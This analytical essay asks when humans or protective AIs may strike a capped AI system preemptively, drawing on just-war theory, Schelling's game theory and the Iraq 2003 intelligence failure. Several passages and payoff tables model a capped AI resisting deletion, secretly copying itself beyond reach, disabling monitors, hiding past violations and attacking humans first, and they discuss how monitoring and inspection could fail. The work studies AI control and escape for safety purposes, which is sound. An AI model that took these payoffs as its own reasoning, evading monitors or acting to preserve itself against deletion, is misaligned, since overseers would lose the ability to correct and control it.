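Luban gives three reasons against permitting strikes before an attack is imminent, all of which apply even to states acting in good faith. First, the permission would make more wars legitimate. Second, it would do so where judgment is least reliable, since reasonable people disagree about distant threats, nobody reasons well when the stakes are so high, and even the leaders of the threatening state may not know what they will want in a few years. Third, it would make rivals legitimate targets for each other, and therefore more dangerous to each other. Luban adds that governments can exaggerate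 threats, but he puts less weight on this because the other three problems would remain even if everyone were honest.

All three reasons also apply to AI. New training may change an AI's goals, so even the AI may be unable to know what it will intend in a year. A general permission to strike any system that could become dangerous would also make targets of the protective AIs, since they are powerful and keep getting stronger. A protective AI working for one government could use that permission to strike one working for another.

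Luban allows one narrow exception. The likely victim of a rogue state may strike it preventively, but third parties may not. He identifies a rogue state by its militarism, an ideology that favors violence, a record of acting on that ideology and a growing capacity to do harm. In such a case, he suggests, imminence can be a matter of probability rather than time, so an attack that is almost certain may count as imminent even if it isn't coming soon.

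Luban then shows how easily this idea can be taken too far. Suppose that the chance of an attack is 10 percent in any one year and that an attack counts as imminent when its probability reaches 80 percent. If p is the yearly chance and the years are independent, the chance of at least one attack within N years is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which passes 80 percent after a little over 15 years. By this reasoning, a state could call the attack imminent today, although the rival probably has no plan to attack. The total grows only because circumstances or intentions may change over a long period. He therefore wants the probability to be based on facts about the adversary's history, policy and aims.

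With AI, the same mistake can come from adding up risk across systems instead of years. If 200 capped systems each have an independent 1 percent chance of breaking their agreements this year, the chance that at least one will do so is about 87 percent. But each system is still 99 percent likely to comply, so the total is no reason to strike any particular one.

The table shows how these tests would rule on destroying the system's copies at three stages.

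| Test | Only the chip order is known, six months ahead | A week before delivery, investigators find a plan to disable the monitors | The chips are running and the system is about to disable the monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest reading of Article 51 | No | No | Not until it attacks |
| Caroline standard | No | No, because there is time for other means | Yes, against the copies taking part |
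| Walzer's test | No | Only if nothing milder would remove the danger | Yes, if nothing milder would work |
| Luban's exception | No | Only if the system also has a record of hostile acts | Yes, as ordinary self-defense |

These tests come from the law and ethics of war, so they suit destructive strikes best. Reading a system's logs or slowing it down is closer to a police search than to burning a steamboat, and someone who holds the middle view can permit these measures long before an attack is imminent.

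### Two attempts to stretch imminence

In September 2002, a year after al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States, the Bush administration published a National Security Strategy that proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat". The administration argued that older law judged imminence by visible signs, such as armies and fleets gathering for an attack, but that terrorists and rogue states could hide weapons of mass destruction and use them without warning. The United States would therefore act if necessary, even without knowing when or where an enemy would strike.

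The strategist Colin Gray distinguishes preemption, which is not controversial, from prevention, and finds that the arguments of those years were really about prevention. The administration promised not to use force in every case and warned other nations against using preemption as a pretext. But it set no standard of evidence, and it argued that a greater threat makes a stronger case for acting under uncertainty. By that reasoning, a large enough danger could justify a strike on thin evidence. The chip order would easily qualify, since nobody knows when or where the system might attack, or whether it will. The invasion of Iraq six months later damaged the doctrine's reputation.

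State practice may nevertheless have moved a little in the administration's direction. Many states condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but almost none objected when it bombed a Syrian one in 2007, although Syria was still some way from making a weapon. Deeks thinks governments may be starting to treat weapons of mass destruction as a special case, but she cautions that a single example cannot prove it.

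Grimal and Pollard would broaden the meaning of imminence for a different reason. In their argument the AI itself decides whether to strike, and the case for letting it strike earlier depends on how well a future AI could predict events. They complain that a state that waits for missiles to fly may have nothing left to defend, so that its response is closer to revenge than to defense. Human leaders have to wait because they cannot tell whether a distant threat will materialize. They argue that an AI that had calculated every move and countermove could establish in advance that an attack was coming and that force would be the last resort when it came.

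One proposed test has three phases. The AI first confirms that the threat is real and grave and that the adversary will be able to carry it out. It then judges necessity as of the moment of attack instead of today, even if that moment is years away. Finally, it checks the target. It may aim only at military objectives, may not cause excessive harm to civilians, and must consider what will happen after the fighting, including whether anyone could repair the damage.

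Grimal and Pollard try the test on an invented island state, Europa, whose enemy has built up its forces for 15 years, launched cyberattacks and moved troops nearby. Current law does not yet allow Europa to use force. If Europa's AI calculated that an attack had become inevitable without further action, they would let it start a propaganda campaign, even one meant to lead other people to use force against the enemy. They are less definite about letting an AI order direct force.

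Grimal and Pollard admit that no present technology can predict so well, and they discuss a worrying failure in which a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty prevented a disaster by trusting his own judgment instead. They reply that arguments about the future should not rest on old technology. But better technology may not remove the difficulty for a protective AI, which would have to predict another AI that might be just as capable and might know it was being watched. Grimal and Pollard themselves expect opposing AIs to bluff each other, perhaps until both become useless.

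A forecast that an attack is inevitable "without further action" also does not establish which action is needed. If holding the chips at the warehouse would prevent the attack, destroying the system is not a last resort, however good the forecast is. And if the protective AI cannot explain its forecast, the humans would be striking only because the AI told them an attack was coming.

### Hidden preparation and sudden attack

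Imminence works well as a rule when preparation is visible and there is time to respond, as when an army has to mobilize. Deeks notes that terrorist groups give few of the usual military signals, and that a cyberattack may be so fast that a state forbidden to act until the last moment could not stop it. In *On the importance of a drawn sword*, Clough and Stiltner (2007) discuss the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius's objection to attacking people for what they are feared to intend, and ask what would count as a drawn sword today. For an AI, this might be a few lines of code on a computer it already controls.

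The attack could then be over before any human had read the alert. Grimal and Pollard note that the trading firm Knight Capital was ruined in 45 minutes in 2012 when its automated trading went wrong, and that trading algorithms once exchanged 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds. OpenAI's 30-minute window for checking severe alerts would be far too long for an attack that fast.

Hidden preparation and sudden attack call for different remedies, and striking earlier is not obviously the right one for either. If an AI hides its preparations, anyone who wants to strike early would have to do so based on its capabilities alone, and would hit every capable system, including the harmless ones. Better inspection would help more, and the agreement could require the system to keep readable logs and report where its copies run. To counter a sudden attack, humans could decide in advance which signs of attack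 would justify cutting the system off, and let a protective AI do it within a second of seeing them.

These remedies fail when the first step of an attack is both invisible and irreversible. For example, a system might copy itself to a computer that nobody can reach, and a response one second later would be too late. In such cases, the rule does seem to require humans to wait until they have lost.

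### Imminence as the last chance to act

The best reply is that a state had to wait until an attack was near only because it could usually still defend itself until then. Where that is no longer true, the defender may act at the last point at which a strike would still work. Deeks describes a school of lawyers who say nearly this. They would let a state use its last window of opportunity against an adversary that has both the intent and the capacity to attack. For example, they would let it bomb a weapons store if it had concrete intelligence that the owner was about to hand nuclear weapons to terrorists, but not out of a general concern that the owner might do so someday.

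This deals with the copy that cannot be recalled, but it also makes permission to strike depend on the defender's own capabilities. Humans who have good monitors and can shut down any data center within minutes reach their last chance to act later than humans who have neglected their defenses, so carelessness would give a defender a wider right to strike. The rule would have to exclude cases where the defender could reasonably have kept a later chance open.

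A more serious problem is that the last chance to stop an attack can pass when no attack is coming. An AI that is growing quickly may be easier to stop today than it will ever be again, but anyone who strikes for that reason alone is making the preventive argument. Suppose ten systems are each about to become unstoppable, and each has a 10 percent chance of attacking. A rule based only on whether the last chance to stop a system is about to pass would allow humans to strike all ten, although on average only one would have attacked.

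The old requirement that an attack be near ensured that no milder means remained, and it gave the adversary time to reveal what it meant to do. The last-chance version ensures only that no milder means remain. Unless it separately requires evidence of intent, it again allows preventive strikes. The lawyers Deeks describes do require such evidence, but she finds that they struggle to say what kind of intelligence is enough and how confident a state must be in it.

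Vergara (2023), in *Rethinking Preemption And Prevention*, proposes relying entirely on evidence. He considers a war preemptive if it is certain that the other side will violate rights without justification, however distant the violation is. This standard avoids the problem of the closing window, because a window can close even when no violation is certain. But humans might never reach certainty about an AI whose mind they can barely read. If they accepted a high probability instead, they would be relying on Luban's exception again and would need facts about the particular system to support that estimate.

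In the computing case, suppose the chips arrive tomorrow and would let the system copy itself beyond anyone's reach. If investigators have found messages in which the system plans to use the chips to disable the monitors, the restated rule permits a strike tonight with the mildest measure that would work. If after six months they have only the order and an account that nobody can explain, the rule does not permit a strike. The chips would then arrive, and if the system had hidden its plan well enough, the humans would have given up their last chance to stop it.

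## The case against striking first

On the strictest view, protective AIs should act only after a breach. In a stronger version, they would also be built so that they could not act sooner. Proponents accept that a well-hidden plan may succeed in exchange for giving an AI that keeps its agreement a reason to go on keeping it, which a policy of striking on suspicion can take away.

### Threats and assurances

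In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied threats between nuclear powers, argues that a threat is meant to give somebody a choice. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also believes "And if you stop I won't". A listener who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. Schelling adds that an enemy who thinks an attack is coming anyway has more reason to do what the threat was meant to prevent, and to do it sooner.

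A protective AI that acts on suspicion weakens this assurance, because it will sometimes suspect systems that have done nothing wrong. Suppose a capped system means humans no harm and wants only to keep running. Undisturbed operation is worth 10 to it, and destruction is worth 0. If it secretly copies itself to other machines, it gets 8 when humans leave it alone, because hiding uses resources, and 4 when they strike, because some copies survive. A surprise attack on the humans is worth 5, because it has an even chance of winning. The table is based on the assumption that humans strike an innocent system equally often whether or not it is hiding copies.

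| What the system does | Humans never strike without a breach | They strike on suspicion half the time | They strike on suspicion nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies openly | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Hides copies of itself | 8 | 6 | 4.4 |
| Attacks first | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The system's goals are the same in every column, but its best choice changes from complying to hiding to attacking. With these invented numbers, it starts to hide when the chance of a strike passes one third and attacks when it passes three quarters. No sensible protective AI would make so many mistakes in one year, but even a 5 percent yearly chance of a mistaken strike adds up to more than one third within eight years. Hiding would also make the system look guilty, although a party may conceal things for other reasons, as Saddam Hussein did before 2003.

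The result depends heavily on how harsh the strike is. If humans only paused the system, and it lost 1 from being paused, open compliance would be worth at least 9 to it however often they did so, and hiding would never be the better choice. The argument from assurance is therefore much stronger against deleting a suspected system than against pausing it, as long as the system has good reason to believe that the pause will end.

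Schelling also describes a weakness in waiting for a breach. A child told not to go in the water will sit on the bank with his feet in it, then stand up, then wade a little, until his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. An AI could test a computing cap the same way, exceeding it by 1 percent for an hour and then by 2 percent for a day. Humans who had only one severe penalty would hesitate to use it for any single step. They would need small penalties for small breaches, applied from the start.

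### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Humans may be as frightened as the AI. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

In Schelling's model, each side gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both attack at once. A side that attacks alone gets h and its victim gets −h. As long as h is less than 1, peace is the best outcome for both. But each side may still attack through error or irrationality, with probability P. Waiting is then worth (1 − P) − Ph, while attacking is worth h(1 − P), so a rational side waits only if:

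P < 1 − h

If h is 0.5, both sides can wait as long as neither is more than 50 percent likely to attack irrationally. Neither side attacks on purpose until that threshold is passed, and then both do. This version therefore doesn't produce the step-by-step buildup of fear that Schelling was asking about, in which each side's worry adds to the other's.

Fear can escalate when both sides rely on imperfect warning systems. Such a system may mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or the reverse, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A side that becomes more afraid will usually accept weaker evidence of an attack. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other side reason to accept weaker evidence too. Something similar could happen between a protective AI and a capped system it monitors, if the capped system watches for signs of its own deletion.

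If a surprise attack by either side succeeds only with probability Q, the condition becomes P < 1 − Qh. With Q at one half and h still at 0.5, the threshold rises from 50 to 75 percent. Schelling concludes that a side may gain by visibly weakening its own ability to surprise the enemy, or even by paying to improve the enemy's warning system. Humans who did this would give the capped AI less to fear and would be less tempted to strike. The AI could still gain as much by surprising them, so they would still need defenses of their own.

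### Why a promise may not be enough

A promise not to strike reassures an AI only if the AI believes it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, doubt that it would. They are concerned with AIs of roughly human ability whose goals differ somewhat from people's. Under present law such a system is its owner's property, and the owner has good reason to switch it off or retrain it as soon as a more obedient one is available. The AI can foresee this and has reason to resist, and the police and the army would take the owner's side. Salib and Goldstein represent the resulting conflict with these payoffs, in which only the order of the numbers matters:

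| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| The AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do the humans. Each side therefore ends up with 1,000, when each could have had 3,000 if both had held back, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

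Threats of punishment add nothing here, because the AI already expects humans to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein argue that a legal right not to be deleted, which is close to what a rule against striking first would offer, would probably fail for two reasons. First, it would take value from humans without creating any, so they would be tempted to withdraw it, particularly if they saw the AI growing stronger. Second, it works only for some payoffs. If humans kept the AI alive but made it work for them, they would have to leave it more than 1,000 to prevent a rebellion, and keep more than 3,000 themselves to do better than if they left it alone. They can do both if a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999.

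A promise not to strike first might be unenforceable, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, there might be no court left and nobody to sue. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the rights that corporations already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Courts could then enforce ordinary bargains, such as a vaccine in return for computing power. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have taken by force, so both have reason to keep trading.

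This calculation leaves out the chance that trade will end early. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if the AI faces a fixed chance of destruction in each round, its expected earnings cannot exceed 3 divided by that chance, which is less than 5,000 once the chance is greater than about 1 in 1,667. On these numbers, even a rare mistaken deletion would bring back the AI's reason to attack. Striking on suspicion is therefore hard to combine with keeping peace through trade, unless the strikes are mild or the rounds of trade are very short.

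With trade, the game becomes a stag hunt, but each side should still attack if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs rights would help by signaling that humans mean to cooperate. As evidence that trade makes people more peaceful, they cite a randomized trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. How far this result applies to AIs is unknown.

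Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if AIs became better than humans at everything. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she does better to pay an accountant $300 than to lose $500 of legal work. An AI with valuable uses for all its time might hire people for the same reason. The argument fails for an AI that could defeat humans at almost no loss to itself, or that had enough computing power to do every task itself.

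An AI with property could also buy the means to become more dangerous, which is what supporters of early strikes fear. Salib and Goldstein would let the law withdraw an AI's rights if it used its wealth to increase its ability to harm humans. A cap on computing could be one condition of keeping those rights. Property rights might even make the suspicious chip order easier to interpret, because an AI that could openly buy what it was allowed to have would have fewer innocent reasons to buy chips through somebody else.

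### Protective AIs that cannot strike first

Humans could also give up the ability to strike first. One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas for how the United States might reassure its rivals is the active shield, a weapon with built-in limits that let it fire only after an attack. A protective AI built this way could stop a system that had broken its agreement, but not one that was merely under suspicion.

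Rivals would need to be sure that the shield's limits were real, that nobody could remove them, and that the United States was not building replacements without them. Shields would also have to make up a large part of the US arsenal, since otherwise the country could attack with its other weapons. This requirement is especially hard to meet for AI, because the owner of a data center could still turn off the power, however well engineers limited the protective system. A shield can reassure the capped AI about attacks by other machines, but it does little to reassure it about the people who own its hardware.

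Patell and Guest also admit that someone might fool the shield. An operator who wanted to strike first could feed it false evidence of an attack to unlock it. An adversary could hide a real attack so that the defenders' weapons would not fire. Each side would have a reason to argue for triggers that it secretly knew how to fake.

Simpler limits would make a protective AI harder to fool. A missile that shuts down in a rival's airspace only has to determine where it is, not who started the war. Similarly, engineers could give a protective AI credentials to pause a system but not delete it, or access only to data centers covered by the agreement. A breach of a computing cap is also easier to check than an attack, because it depends on how many chips are running, not on anyone's intentions. An operator could still fake the chip count, so the AI would need its own access to the meter.

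Even imperfect limits can be useful. Patell and Guest point out that a rival's calculations would change if a defensive strike were likely to succeed and a first strike were likely to fail. They also sketch a reverse arrangement, in which a first strike automatically disables some of the striker's own assets, such as the power supply to its military data centers. A false alarm would then disable the assets of a party that had not struck.

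### Agents that nobody has seen

The bargaining model and Salib and Goldstein's game both have only two players, humans and AI. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam 2026) considers an agent that cannot be sure who else is there. It starts from the Dark Forest argument, best known from a novel by Liu Cixin, that a civilization should destroy any other it detects. Dam treats the problem more generally, with an agent that has found another nearby and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. Agents that the first agent has not noticed might then attack it in response, help it, or strike the other agent themselves.

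Dam first finds the course that would give the agent the longest expected survival if no unseen agent acted. He then asks at what probability of unseen agents acting that answer becomes unreliable. Without further assumptions, this threshold is always below one half.

His worked example should favor striking, because the nearby agent is known to attack at every later opportunity. Over three periods, an agent that strikes can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 of them, and an agent that does nothing 1.91, so striking gains 0.722 of a period. Unseen agents could shift the comparison by up to 0.9 against striking. The threshold is 0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9), or about 0.445. It falls as the agent looks further ahead, to 0.398 with six later periods and 0.039 with two hundred. This weakens preventive arguments, which usually rest on the distant future.

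Above the threshold of 0.445, facts about the nearby agent are no longer enough to justify a strike, because under some possible beliefs about the unseen agents, another course would be better. Striking may still be right, but anyone arguing for it has to offer evidence about the unseen agents too. In the computing case, these might include hidden copies of the suspected system, a foreign AI, or other capped AIs that are watching how humans treat this one.

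Dam makes an exception for an agent that knows every other course would destroy it. This would cover humans who knew that the capped system would wipe them out unless they struck tonight, but not humans who only suspected it. The result also doesn't show that restraint is right. Dam says that it recommends no course, and an argument for doing nothing fails in the same way if it ignores unseen agents. Collaboration does somewhat better. If the agent fully understands its neighbor and assumes that no unseen agent will help it, the threshold for collaborating can come close to one, while the threshold for striking stays below one half.

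### If the first attack is also the last

The strongest objection to waiting is that humans could keep their promise not to strike first and then lose everything in an attack that leaves no one to respond.

Nuclear strategists faced a similar problem. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, a summary of Schelling's book, explains that a gunslinger must shoot first because he will probably not live to shoot back. A country whose missiles can survive an attack does not need to strike first, and its enemy has little to gain by attacking. Schelling therefore considered how many missiles a country would have left after the other side struck first. By that measure, having more missiles can be safer than having fewer.

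Humans could likewise rely on defenses that would survive a surprise attack instead of striking first. They could run protective AIs of different designs on separate hardware, keep some of them off the network, and station people who could cut the power by hand. In the first table, a surprise attack was worth 5 to the capped system because it had an even chance of winning 10. If surviving defenses reduced that chance to one in ten, the attack would be worth 1.

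Inspection could provide much of the remaining protection. In an essay on arms control, Schelling (2005) recommended that countries collaborate militarily with potential enemies to make war less likely. A human–AI agreement could let inspectors read the system's logs, count its chips and hold any unexplained shipment. Because the system would have agreed to these measures in advance, humans could use them without breaking their assurance.

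This reply succeeds only if the defenses can survive attacks that nobody has thought of. Ten protective AIs built from the same model may share a flaw and fail together. The surviving AIs must be able to reach the attacker, which may be impossible if it has copied itself to machines that humans cannot find. Inspectors must notice a breach in time, and automated monitoring like Anthropic's may miss it. The defenses must also keep improving as the suspected AI does, or humans will again be tempted to strike while they still can.

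Deterrence also requires that the AI care about what it would lose. If winning were worth 100 to it rather than 10, a one-in-ten chance of victory would be as good as a lifetime of compliance. The more an AI could gain by taking over, the better the defenses would have to be, and no defense could deter an AI indifferent to its own destruction.

Some of these conditions apply to a first strike too, since humans who cannot find an AI's copies after an attack probably could not have found them the day before. Striking first has a clear advantage only if humans can reach the whole system now but will soon lose that ability. When the chip order is first discovered, they have six months to prevent that loss.

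## How intent was misread before the 2003 invasion of Iraq

Anyone who claims that a system plans to break an agreement is judging its intentions. Governments have to make such judgments about each other, and the American and British case for invading Iraq in March 2003 is a well-documented example of getting one wrong. Both governments argued that Saddam Hussein was hiding chemical and biological weapons and seeking nuclear ones, and that waiting was too dangerous. But Iraq had destroyed its hidden chemical and biological stocks soon after the Gulf War of 1991 and stopped work on nuclear weapons that year.

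Several official inquiries have reconstructed what went wrong. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) draws on staff interviews with more than 200 people. In the same year, Charles Duelfer published the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion. The WMD Commission, led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman, told President Bush in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their prewar judgments, as the Arms Control Association reported. The Iraq chapter of the commission's report, *Case Study*, compares the prewar intelligence with the Survey Group's findings. In Britain, Lord Butler's review (2004) concluded that the government's public dossier had put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear. Sir John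 Chilcot's inquiry (2016) examined the whole decision to go to war.

### What the agencies judged in October 2002

In September 2002, during the debate over war, American senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative joint report that US intelligence agencies write. These estimates usually take months, but the senators wanted this one in three weeks. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate report, the agencies had never before devoted an estimate to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The table compares the estimate's main judgments with the Iraq Survey Group's findings.

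| Subject | Judgment in October 2002 | Confidence | Found after the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its program and would probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | No attempt to rebuild after 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons, and mobile plants to make more | High | No stockpiles and no mobile plants |
| Chemical | Iraq had weapons, probably 100 to 500 metric tons of agent, and was making more | High that it had weapons | Only leftover munitions from before 1991 |
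| Missiles | Some could fly beyond the UN limit of 150 km | High | Correct, though wrong in many details |
| Drones | Iraq was developing one, probably to deliver biological agents | Not rated separately | Meant for reconnaissance and electronic warfare |

The agencies were much less sure what Saddam would do with such weapons. In the estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002), they had low confidence about when he would use them, whether he would secretly attack the United States and whether he would share them with al-Qaeda. They thought he was holding back from terrorist attacks on the United States for fear of strengthening its case for war, but would probably attempt them if he believed an attack was about to topple him. Their analysis therefore implied that an invasion could provoke the attack that Americans feared.

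Few readers of the classified National Intelligence Estimate would have noticed how thin the evidence was. The agencies twice stated that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program before admitting, on page 13, that they knew less about the program than they had before the Gulf War. The public version was even blunter. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the words that appeared only in the classified text. Officials also dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the key judgments while reconciling the two versions.

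### Curveball

The judgment about Iraq's biological weapons rested mostly on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball who wanted asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile units, and that he had seen an accident in 1998 that killed 12 workers. The Germans refused to let Americans question him but passed on his statements. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him without trying to check who he was.

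CIA analysts inferred that Iraq had made its laboratories mobile to evade inspectors. The account from the source code-named Curveball was detailed and matched what they already believed, and contractors who copied the design found that it worked. The estimate cited several sources, but besides Curveball there were only three, each of whom had provided one report. One of them had links to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labeled him a fabricator in May 2002 but never recalled his report, so analysts used it again. Another source retracted his account after the invasion.

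The rival explanation was that Curveball had invented his account, and the WMD Commission found that doubts about him went back years. In May 2000 an American official met him and noticed that he had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In 2001 two foreign services noted that satellite images showed a wall across the path his trucks supposedly used. Analysts guessed that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive anyone studying the images. In April 2002 another foreign service reported that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of what he said.

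The clearest warning came that autumn, when a German official told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator and had suffered a nervous breakdown. In December, one of the division chief's subordinates argued at a heated meeting that nobody should rely on Curveball. A weapons analyst replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and backed by another source. The official who had called the meeting sided with the analyst, whom he considered the expert on the case.

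The criticism became milder as it moved up the CIA. The division chief remembers warning both the agency's deputy director and its director, George Tenet, shortly before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003. Neither remembers such a warning. After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995 and had been abroad at the time of the supposed accident. The CIA did not question him directly until March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and in May the agency withdrew his reports.

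His story had already influenced other judgments. Some chemical weapons analysts had been starting to think that Iraq had little left. They changed their minds because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

### The aluminum tubes and the mapping software

In March 2001, US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized overseas. The CIA inferred from the strong alloy, high price and very exact dimensions that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, whose expertise was in conventional weapons, added that the tubes were poorly suited to rockets.

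Experts at the Department of Energy thought Iraq wanted the aluminum tubes for 81-millimeter artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed. In 1996 Iraq had declared to inspectors that it made rockets from tubes of the same alloy and size. The price of up to $17.50 a tube was not suspiciously high, since an American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for tubes with looser specifications. A program to build one bomb a year would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this inefficient size. Iraq was ordering enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, more machines than any country secretly seeking the bomb had ever run.

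All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and many analysts treated this as evidence that Iraq intended to use them that way. They took Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets to be a cover story. The two rocket analysts at the army center did not know the dimensions of Iraq's existing rockets. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

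The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the tubes were for rockets, even though Iraq had made earlier rockets from less exact tubes and was accepting lower-quality local ones just before the war. The group attributed the tighter specifications to frightened engineers who wanted to look as if they were solving the rockets' accuracy problems. Analysts who assumed the buyer was rational would have found this hard to guess.

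The Energy Department's experts were right about the tubes, yet the department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. It relied partly on reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. Those reports were based on forged documents, one of which mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. A department analyst later told the WMD Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding the program.

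An Iraqi buying agent had ordered autopilots for drones, along with software containing maps of all 50 American states. The estimate said this strongly suggested that Iraq was interested in attacking the United States with drones. The agent told a foreign intelligence service that he had ordered the maps by mistake, because he was afraid of leaving out a part the system needed. A CIA analyst saw that the seller's website didn't list the maps on the same page as the autopilots and concluded that he was lying. The analyst then found that an earlier version of the page had offered them together. Doubts about the inference reached Tenet only after the meeting that approved the estimate, and he kept the word "strongly". Bush mentioned the drones in a speech on October 7, and the CIA had backed away from the claim by the following March.

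The drone maps are the closest parallel to the suspicious chip order, which could also look like part of a plan because investigators have not seen what the buyer saw.

### The inference from concealment

Iraq did have a history of deception. American agencies had badly underestimated its nuclear program before the Gulf War, and inspectors then spent years extracting admissions. After Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of his weapons programs, fled in 1995, the regime released documents it had been hiding. In 1998 it stopped cooperating with inspectors altogether. After that the agencies had so little new information that a senior policymaker described them as "running on fumes".

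Analysts assumed that whatever Iraq could not account for still existed. The lower figure of 100 metric tons of chemical agent came largely from discrepancies in Iraq's records. Analysts inferred recent production from satellite images of tanker trucks at ammunition depots. Such trucks had carried chemical weapons in the 1980s, so analysts inferred that the trucks were carrying them again. Because there were many shipments, they inferred that the army already had the weapons, and therefore that Iraq had made more within the past year. Each inference was uncertain, but the agencies did not account for that uncertainty in the next one.

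Ordinary maintenance and supply traffic could also explain the trucks, and the agency that analyzes satellite images adopted that explanation after the war. Analysts had not fully considered it before the war. They also did not know that satellite coverage of suspected sites had more than doubled from 2001 to 2002. Some of the activity that seemed new may have begun earlier without being photographed.

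A more basic explanation was that Iraq no longer had the weapons. The Iraqi government constantly said so, as did several human sources before the war. One source added that Iraq would never admit it had no such weapons, because that would be suicide in the Middle East. CIA officers tended to dismiss such reports as disinformation. In 12 years the agencies produced no analysis of whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons, and a senior intelligence officer thought it would have been very hard to publish the idea even as an exercise. Chilcot found that British intelligence and policymakers had not examined the possibility either.

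The WMD Commission considers it reasonable that analysts suspected Iraq of having weapons of mass destruction, but blames them for becoming so certain of it that they demanded proof Iraq did *not* have them. By then, they could attribute the absence of weapons to Iraq's skill at hiding them.

### Why Iraq acted as if it were guilty

Saddam first tried to hide most of his programs in 1991, expecting the inspections to be brief. When they proved thorough, he had Kamil destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. He told very few people, and Iraq kept no adequate record of what it had destroyed. As a result, when he later wanted the UN to lift its economic sanctions, he could not prove that the weapons were gone.

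In *Cheater's Dilemma*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020) explains that Saddam Hussein was unlikely to end the sanctions by revealing more about past weapons, but would not end them by continued denial either. A party with a clean record could have gained trust by opening its files. Iraq became more truthful when it released hidden documents in 1995, but the release also confirmed that it had been lying and gave inspectors reason to think it was still hiding something.

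Saddam also wanted his neighbors to fear him. Duelfer's group concluded that he thought it too dangerous to reveal clearly that he had no such weapons, especially to Iran, which he had attacked with chemical weapons in the 1980s. Iraqi officials withheld cooperation even when they had nothing incriminating to hide, because a successful inspection would have exposed the country's weakness. Saddam needed to convince the UN that he was disarmed while leaving Iran in doubt, and he never found a way to do both.

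Saddam could not fully control his officials, even though they were terrified of him. Braut-Hegghammer describes pervasive principal-agent problems, in which subordinates do not do what their leader wants. According to *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's announcement of her seminar, officials behaved as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered them in August 1995 to cooperate fully. Foreign observers could easily mistake this behavior for his policy. His generals were surprised when he told them in December 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, and many senior commanders apparently still believed that some were in reserve.

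An AI with a past violation could face the same dilemma. If it expected humans to delete it for admitting the violation, it might hide the evidence long after the violation had ended, and if it later decided to cooperate, some of its copies might not follow. Humans could reduce the problem by promising a mild penalty for violations that an AI reports voluntarily, though they would need to keep the promise the first time it worked to their disadvantage.

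### What inspectors found in early 2003

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. Hans Blix's UN commission, which covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles, carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before the inspectors left in March. They found a few empty chemical warheads and missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit, which Iraq began to destroy on their orders. They found no stockpiles or mobile weapons laboratories.

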